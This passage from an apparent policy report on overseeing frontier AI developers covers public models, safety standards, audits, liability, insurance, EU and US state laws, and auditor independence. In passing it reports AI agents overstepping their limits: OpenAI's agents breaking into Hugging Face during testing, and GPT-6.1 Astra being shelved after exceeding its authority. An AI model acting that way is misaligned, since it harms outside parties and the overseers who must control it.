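Public development can still improve service where companies see little profit. The developers trained Apertus on text in more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Singapore supports SEA-LION, a family of models for South-east Asian languages. SUTD's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* argues that such models matter even if they never outperform frontier models, because global models may neglect local languages and customs.

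Apertus also allows safety work that outsiders cannot do on Claude or GPT. Its developers published the training data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training. A researcher can trace a harmful answer to the training text that caused it, remove that text, retrain a small version and see whether the behaviour disappears. Because the model is open, anyone can also strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The danger is small at Apertus's level of capability, but a public body would be reckless to release a model like Mythos in the same way.

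### Whether a small public developer can influence the leaders

Some methods developed on small models later work on large ones. In 2023 Anthropic researchers found a way to identify recognisable concepts inside a tiny model, and in 2024 they applied it to one of the company's commercial models. Public researchers could supply similar methods, and companies would have a commercial reason to adopt any that were cheap to use.

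The dangers of frontier AI that worry people most are harder to study this way. A model too weak for complicated tasks can't exceed its authority in the way that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A public developer that wanted to study those failures would need to build a frontier model or require companies to provide access to one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public entrant can sometimes help, but only a serious competitor affects what other developers do. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on research computing, building one might cost as much as half of NASA's budget of about $25 billion a year, not counting salaries. The United States could afford that, but a developer with enough money to compete would also come under pressure to win.

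President Franklin Roosevelt hoped that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company founded in 1933, would serve as a yardstick for judging private electricity prices. Customers could compare prices because a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever sells it. AI models differ, so the publicly developed model Apertus can't serve as a yardstick for the price of a frontier model, but it can help people judge how open companies are. If a small public team can publish its training data and test results, a company that won't do the same has to give a reason other than difficulty. Security may well be a good reason for the most dangerous models.

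## Public oversight of privately owned developers

Under public oversight, an outside body inspects, approves or sanctions a developer that remains privately owned. The owners keep the profits and the managers still make most decisions. Oversight therefore improves safety only if it covers the decisions that affect safety and penalizes careless ones.

### Standards, approval and audits

A minimum standard makes some safety spending compulsory. Like a contract, it works best for measures an inspector can check. Illinois took a looser approach in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover listed subjects, such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, but the developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards.

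The law therefore makes companies' own promises enforceable. Anthropic paid no penalty when it removed its commitment to pause training. A developer in Illinois could still remove such a commitment by publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the state could fine it for breaking the commitment while it was in force. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise little.

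A standard with fixed content would avoid that problem. Tsoy finds that, for ordinary errors, such a standard works whether it applies to the developer or to the businesses that use its AI model. In a simpler theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues, however, weak rules can backfire. When a standard binds every developer, they can pass much of the cost on to customers, but a fixed cost is hardest on the smallest developers.

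Requiring approval before release lets a government block a model, so a developer cannot pay a fine and release it anyway. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation.

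In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can. OpenAI's version would still put some pressure on developers, because they would have to publish the findings and their response, and worried customers could wait before using the model.

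Neither kind of evaluation would cover everything that happens before release. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Waiting for approval also delays revenue, which a company with large reserves can survive more easily than a new one. Customers get new models later, and existing models face less competition in the meantime.

An audit checks whether a developer did what it said it would do. In Illinois, the auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid notes or copies and may redact the published report. OpenAI's plan includes a similar audit, which Khan objects would test whether the company follows its own framework, not whether its public reports are complete. An audit leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. It should barely affect prices at a company with billions of dollars in sales.

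### Liability, insurance and subsidies

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs. The government does not have to specify safeguards, so the developer can use its own knowledge to choose them. But a hospital that sues after a cyberattack must show that the model contributed to it, and a bankrupt developer cannot pay damages. Liability costs tend to rise with use, so customers will probably bear some of them through higher prices.

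Audits could weaken liability if passing one protected a developer from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have offered such protection. In the version that became law, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. OpenAI's plan also rejects blanket protection, though Khan notes that it leaves lawmakers to write a workable standard.

Compulsory insurance makes money available to victims even when the developer is small. Suppose a developer must buy $10 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of an accident that uses all of it. The premium would be at least $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million a year, but only if the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. Otherwise the premium would stay the same and the developer would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

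A $100 million premium would be trivial for a company with $60 billion in sales but could keep a new company out of the market. If the new company's model were as dangerous as the larger company's, keeping it out might be right, because the public would otherwise bear the risk without compensation. Insurers may be unwilling to cover these risks, however. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

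Subsidies pay for safety work that customers will not buy, without raising prices. The government can enforce delivery of the work it paid for, but it cannot easily stop the developer from cutting its own safety spending. If a company planned to spend $500 million on safety, received a $200 million grant and then spent $550 million in total, the public would have paid $200 million for only $50 million of extra safety work. A government could pay only for spending above an agreed baseline, but it would need audited figures to set one.

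Grants to outside researchers avoid this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for such work in July 2025. OpenAI's plan would let CAISI fund independent organisations that test models. These researchers would still need access to frontier models, which a grant does not give them.

### The rules adopted by December 2026

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself or appointing independent experts to do so.

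*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third US state to regulate large developers' safety practices, after California and New York, and the first to require yearly outside audits. California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. The first lets the state designate expert auditors but does not require any developer to hire one (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The second creates a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from selling the audits the law covers (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

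The White House accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six companies signed it in September. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

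| Rule | Who inspects | Who pays the inspector | What the authorities can stop | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission or experts it appoints | The EU | Sale of a model in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 813, rules due by 2028 | A designated auditor, if the developer hires one | Usually the developer | An auditor's designation | None for developers |
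| California AB 1405, from 2029 | A registered auditor | Usually the company under audit | Audits by unregistered auditors | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | The developer | No release on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State officials review reports, with no compulsory audit | No outside auditor to pay | No release on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
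| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Presumably the developer | Nothing | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. That standard mainly requires disclosure. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The state dropped the ban and cut the fines before the law took effect.

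### What the largest fine would deter

A developer could profit from breaking the European rules even if it paid the maximum fine. For a company with $60 billion in yearly sales, the maximum of 3% is $1.8 billion. Suppose a new model would raise its sales by a fifth, or $1 billion a month. If the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, the model would earn it $850 million a month. Skipping a required test that takes three months would bring in $2.55 billion, or $750 million more than the fine.

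The company might also expect to escape punishment. If it saw a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $450 million, which it could cover by releasing the model 16 days early. The gain from early release would be smaller if customers would otherwise have bought later, and larger if a rival would have won them in the meantime. On the same figures, the model earns about $1.2 million an hour, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois or New York.

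The power to stop sales could deter a developer more than a fine. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's sales, losing that market for six months would cost it $5.1 billion, nearly three times the maximum fine. But a ban would also cut off European hospitals and businesses that relied on the models, so the company might doubt that the Commission would keep it in place for long.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

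In June 2026, the US government intervened in a release decision more than any of the American laws in the table allow. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that the company then limited access to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and shared their details with the authorities. The president's June order had only set up a voluntary process, in which developers could offer models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

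*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He said publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that, on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations.

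Altman's distinction between testing a model and choosing its customers is a good one, because choosing customers also affects competition among the businesses that want to use the model. A bank with early access could search its software for flaws weeks before a rival could. Safety may be a reason to give access first to companies that run critical systems, but officials could use the same power to help their friends.

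Outsiders can't judge whether the delay prevented any harm, because the government has kept its review process confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Some details of a dangerous capability should stay secret, but that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long a review lasts or how a developer can appeal.

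### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer could influence decisions long before release. They might notice when a researcher dismisses an odd result without investigating it, and they could check claims about how much computing power goes to safety. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who can only write reports depends on others to act on them. A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away when their findings become inconvenient. A law could address both problems by giving evaluators a right of access and a duty to report serious dangers to a regulator.

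Inspectors who work on site can still miss important information. About 65 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the traders' results out of some of its regular reports to the examiners. AI evaluators would need to choose for themselves which records to examine. They would also need to rotate out after a few years, before they came to think like employees.

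### When oversight becomes control

Soft nationalisation is a gradual increase in state control over private companies through a series of measures, without a transfer of ownership. For AI developers, the measures could start with compulsory reports and on-site officials. The government could later approve customers, take board seats or appoint executives. In 2008, the US government appointed new chief executives at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when it took control of them.

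Analysts who use the term expect the US government to adopt stronger measures as AI becomes more important to national security. They expect a full takeover only as a last resort, because the government can get most of what it wants without one. The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 fit this prediction fairly well.

Oversight becomes control when officials start making the developer's decisions. If a law requires every model to pass a published test, the developer still decides how to pass it and what to do afterwards. Officials influenced who received GPT-5.6 and when the public could have it. For those few weeks the government had much of the control over the release, although OpenAI still decided what to charge and what to build next.

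Letting officials decide when to hold back a model can help when a danger appears that existing rules don't cover. It can also reduce safety, because officials could hold back a safe model until its developer removes a safeguard they dislike. The Pentagon has already tried to use its contracts with Anthropic to get safeguards removed. A law could allow emergency stops but make them expire after 30 days unless the government justified them to a court.

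### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

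Public oversight can fail badly when a regulator relies on the companies it oversees, as happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people in total.

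Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so Boeing had a reason to make the changes look minor. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later disclosed, 39% of the respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing employees was not the only cause of the 737 MAX crashes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying. Delegation had also existed for decades while flying became much safer. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but gave the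 FAA more power over which of the manufacturers' employees could do the work.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than aircraft parts to certify. Khan suggests that with only about five leading developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

A government could also keep private auditors but change who hires them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Auditors whom the factories hired reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their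 pollution.

Illinois could adopt Gujarat's approach with few administrative changes. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect the audit fee the same way and assign the auditors itself. Checking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second auditor can measure the smoke again, because two auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe.

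### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators fund their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and it has worked fairly well. They founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognise poor practice that a general auditor would miss. The institute grades each plant and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

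Nuclear plant operators have good reason to want strict inspections, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also share liability for accidents. Each buys about $500 million of insurance per site, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. This brings total coverage to about $16 billion.

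Peer pressure has not always been enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner changed little until the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to act, and senior executives left. The institute's criticism had more effect once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

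A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to inspect one another. If five developers each agreed to pay up to $20 billion after an accident at any one of them, victims could claim up to $100 billion. The other four developers would together pay up to $80 billion of that.

The pool would also weaken each developer's incentive to prevent accidents. A developer worth $1 trillion would pay all of a $100 billion claim on its own, but only $20 billion as a member of the pool. A safeguard that cut the chance of such an accident by one percentage point would save the developer an expected $200 million instead of $1 billion. The pool would therefore need to charge careless members more, which it could do only if inspectors could identify them.

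AI developers might find peer inspection harder to accept than reactor operators do, because a visiting engineer could learn how a rival trained its model and use those valuable methods at their own company. Independent evaluators could inspect developers instead, although they would know less about current practice.

### Scarce knowledge, industry influence and small rivals

Few people outside the developers know enough to inspect them. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because accountants often lack technical knowledge and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience or independence. According to Khan, there are also no agreed methods for measuring how close AI is to improving itself or escaping control. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with the companies it assesses to develop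 methods for measuring self-improvement.

That arrangement could let the companies shape the rules in their favour. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is constantly open to influence from the party with the most technical knowledge. California's SB 813 offers a partial remedy by requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. A competitor may expose a self-serving claim, but the large companies may still all support rules that only they can afford to follow.

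OpenAI also wants its federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. One national rule would cost developers less to follow than several different ones. But if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working tests, as Khan fears it might, developers would face less oversight than before. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was working.

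Compliance costs matter most to companies just above a size threshold. If an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in sales would spend 2% of its revenue on them, while one with $60 billion would spend less than 0.02%. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier.

Illinois, California and New York all reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold protects most start-ups but exempts some well-funded ones. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it sold any product. A company like that could train a very dangerous model without reaching the revenue threshold. A threshold based on computing power or test results would cover it. The state could use fees from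 the largest developers to pay for the smaller company's audit.
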